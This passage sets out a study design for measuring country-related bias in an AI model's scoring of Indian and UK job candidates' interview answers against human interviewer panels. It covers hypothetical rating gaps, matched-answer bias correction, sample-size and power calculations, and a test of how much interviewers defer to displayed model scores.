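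Interviewers in both countries then rate the answers on the same anchored scale, without seeing the model's scores or one another's. The interviewers' ratings and the model's scores are based on the same corrected transcripts.

Suppose the average ratings come out like this.

| Rater | Indian candidates | UK candidates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian interviewers | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| UK interviewers | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
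| Model | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The model is the strictest rater overall, but this lowers both of its averages and does not affect the gap between them. The two panels rated the same answers, yet their gaps differ by 0.4 points, so at least one panel has a preference related to the candidates' country. The model's gap is 0.2 points larger than the UK panel's and 0.6 points larger than the Indian panel's, so the model is closer to the UK panel.

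These figures do not yet show how much of the gap reflects a true difference in performance. Each rater's gap is that difference plus the rater's own bias, so three gaps cannot determine four unknowns (one true difference and three biases). For example, both panels might share a preference for British English.

The researchers can solve this by adding matched answers. They take a set of answers and write each one in both Indian and British English, with the same content, and mix the versions among the real transcripts so that no interviewer reads both versions of an answer. The true difference between versions is zero, so any gap is bias. Suppose the UK versions score 0.3 points higher with the UK panel, 0.1 lower with the Indian panel and 0.5 higher with the model. Subtracting these biases from the gaps in the table gives

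UK panel: 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3
Indian panel: 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3
Model: 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

All three estimates of the real difference are 0.3 points. Actual data would never fit this neatly, but estimates that roughly agreed would support the method. If they differed widely, that would mean the bias on matched answers does not carry over to real ones, perhaps because the interviewers also react to the kinds of examples candidates choose.

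The number of candidates depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For each candidate, the researchers subtract the human rating from the model's score, then compare the average result between the two groups. If these differences have a standard deviation σ of 0.8 and the researchers want to detect a group difference δ of 0.4 points, about the size of the UK advantage in GPT-4o's hireability scores after controls, then for 80% power at the 5% level each group needs

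*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.16 ≈ 63

candidates. A small correction for estimating σ from the data makes it 64, or 128 in total. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 250 per group.

With 64 candidates per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.28 points either side of the observed difference. If that difference were zero, the researchers could rule out a true difference of 0.4. If it were 0.2, the interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.48, and they could not tell whether the model was biased or fair. Comparing rank agreement would require a larger sample, with about 110 candidates per group needed to distinguish a correlation of 0.6 in one group from 0.3 in the other.

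Adding candidates does not make up for too few interviewers. If individual interviewers' gaps vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two panels of three has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so the 0.4-point disagreement in the example could easily be due to who happened to be on each panel. With 20 interviewers per country, the standard error falls to about 0.09. The workload is manageable, since if three interviewers from each country rate every candidate, each of the 20 would rate about 19 candidates, plus a few matched answers.

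The same interviewers could help measure the effect of human review. Once the interviewers have submitted their own ratings, the researchers would give them new transcripts with model scores attached, having secretly raised or lowered some of the scores by one point. If a one-point change in the displayed score moves the interviewers' ratings by 0.4 points on average, *w* is 0.4. The researchers could then check whether interviewers resist a wrong score better when the candidate comes from their own country.
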